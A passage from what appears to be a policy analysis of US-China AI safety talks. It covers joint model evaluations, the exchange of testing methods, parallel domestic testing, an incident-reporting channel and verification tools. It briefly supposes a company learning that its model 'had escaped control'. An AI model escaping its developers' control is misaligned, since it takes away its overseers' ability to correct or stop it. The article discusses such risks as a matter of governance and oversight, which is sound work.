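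American supporters of cooperation do not always reassure Beijing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that slowing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also argued for keeping the chip controls and slowing China's progress. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" and confrontation, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

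Chips could also become a bargaining point in the talks. Fudan University researchers noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating the dialogue, and expected it to cover export controls as well as the governance of models. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips, because a government that treats safety as a half-hearted concession will not do the work properly. His argument about motivation is sound, but if the Fudan researchers are right about what Beijing expects, a dialogue that excludes chips will offer China less than it hoped for.

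Xiao criticises both governments. She says Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI development as a threat. Beijing, she says, wants talks to be technical rather than political but has not published a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to propose most of the topics. She considers the main obstacles more political than technical. Her argument applies best to the subjects she discusses, such as misuse by criminals, and less well to secure testing of closed models, where the technical problems are still unsolved.

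### Who would run the tests

Even if both leaders wanted joint evaluations, it is unclear which officials would carry them out. Asia Society and Xiao both describe an "expertise-authority gap", meaning the people who understand frontier models usually cannot make decisions for the state, while those who can make them lack the expertise.

CAISI has the US government's largest pool of testing expertise, but its agreements with developers are voluntary and it cannot block a model's release. It is also politically exposed. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The NSA has more influence, but as a spy agency it would be an awkward partner for early talks with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, and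 would have obvious reasons not to show Chinese visitors its methods.

In China, the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science and security, the armed forces and a new network of AI safety institutions all have some claim to authority over AI safety. Asia Society finds that none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks for the state. Its analysts expect the United States and China to build layered technical and political channels rather than sign a single arms control treaty, and they expect this to take at least one to two years.

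### Exchanging test methods

Chinese and American specialists both support sharing ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Xiao wants a joint technical working group to meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and ways of classifying risks. Sheehan considers this one of the most valuable things the talks could produce. He argues that safer models in either country reduce the chance of a cross-border accident, and that a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

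Instructions for finding a dangerous ability in a model may also help someone build it. Sheehan would judge each exchange by weighing its effect on safety against its effect on capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Those figures are only illustrations, and nobody can reliably measure either effect in advance. If an exchange seemed too risky, the experts could discuss general approaches instead. The American benchmark for advanced cyber abilities is also classified, so US officials could not share the test that matters most to their own government.

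### Testing in parallel at home

Sheehan's broader proposal, "AI safety in parallel", would require even less of the two governments. Each would test its own models and improve its safeguards for its own security, and would share some information about its approach with the other. Neither would need to give foreign inspectors access to its models.

According to Sheehan, China already requires companies to register and test their models, though the early rules were mainly about controlling online information. The US executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Both governments could expand these domestic systems without waiting for an agreement.

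But parallel testing would not resolve any of the six doubts about a declared result. Sheehan accepts this and does not expect either side to trust the other. He wants the talks to give each side confidence that the other understands the risks, and acknowledges that this may not be enough.

### Expert meetings and the incident channel

In August 2026, government representatives and think tanks from both countries met in Beijing for the third session of a semi-official dialogue set up in 2023, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Experts at such meetings can explore ideas their governments are not ready to endorse, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. Xiao says Chinese and American researchers also have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. She recommends meeting online or in third countries, where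 researchers could disagree openly without fearing that taking part would make future travel or academic exchanges harder.

The incident channel is the only one of these smaller steps that both governments have formally adopted. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, argues that it requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. It could help them determine whether an AI-driven cyberattack was deliberate. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that it is easily achievable but questions whether they would use it effectively. Lim and Kok point out that it excludes private companies, which is a serious gap because a company would probably be the first to know that its model had escaped control. The channel would also carry only what each government chose to report, so it could not confirm a test result.

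The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* makes a more general case for such channels. It argues that frustrating recent diplomacy leaves little to expect from the talks, but that the two countries should still build connections before the risks become harder to ignore.

### Joint research on verification tools

Joint work on verification tools would help more directly with confirming a test result. In July 2026, AI developers asked the US government to support such tools, and Chinese and Western researchers have already written about them together in the November paper by Shih and colleagues. Engineers could try out enclaves and proofs on open-weight models, so neither country would need to involve its secret ones. Each side could also look for flaws in the equipment before its own secrets depended on it, as American and Soviet scientists did with their measuring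 methods in 1988.

However, the research itself could reveal how each country protects its data centres, or help one side learn to defeat the tools. A government could also use the research to delay a real limit, as some American officials did with CORRTEX. Neither the September texts nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen includes joint research of this kind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
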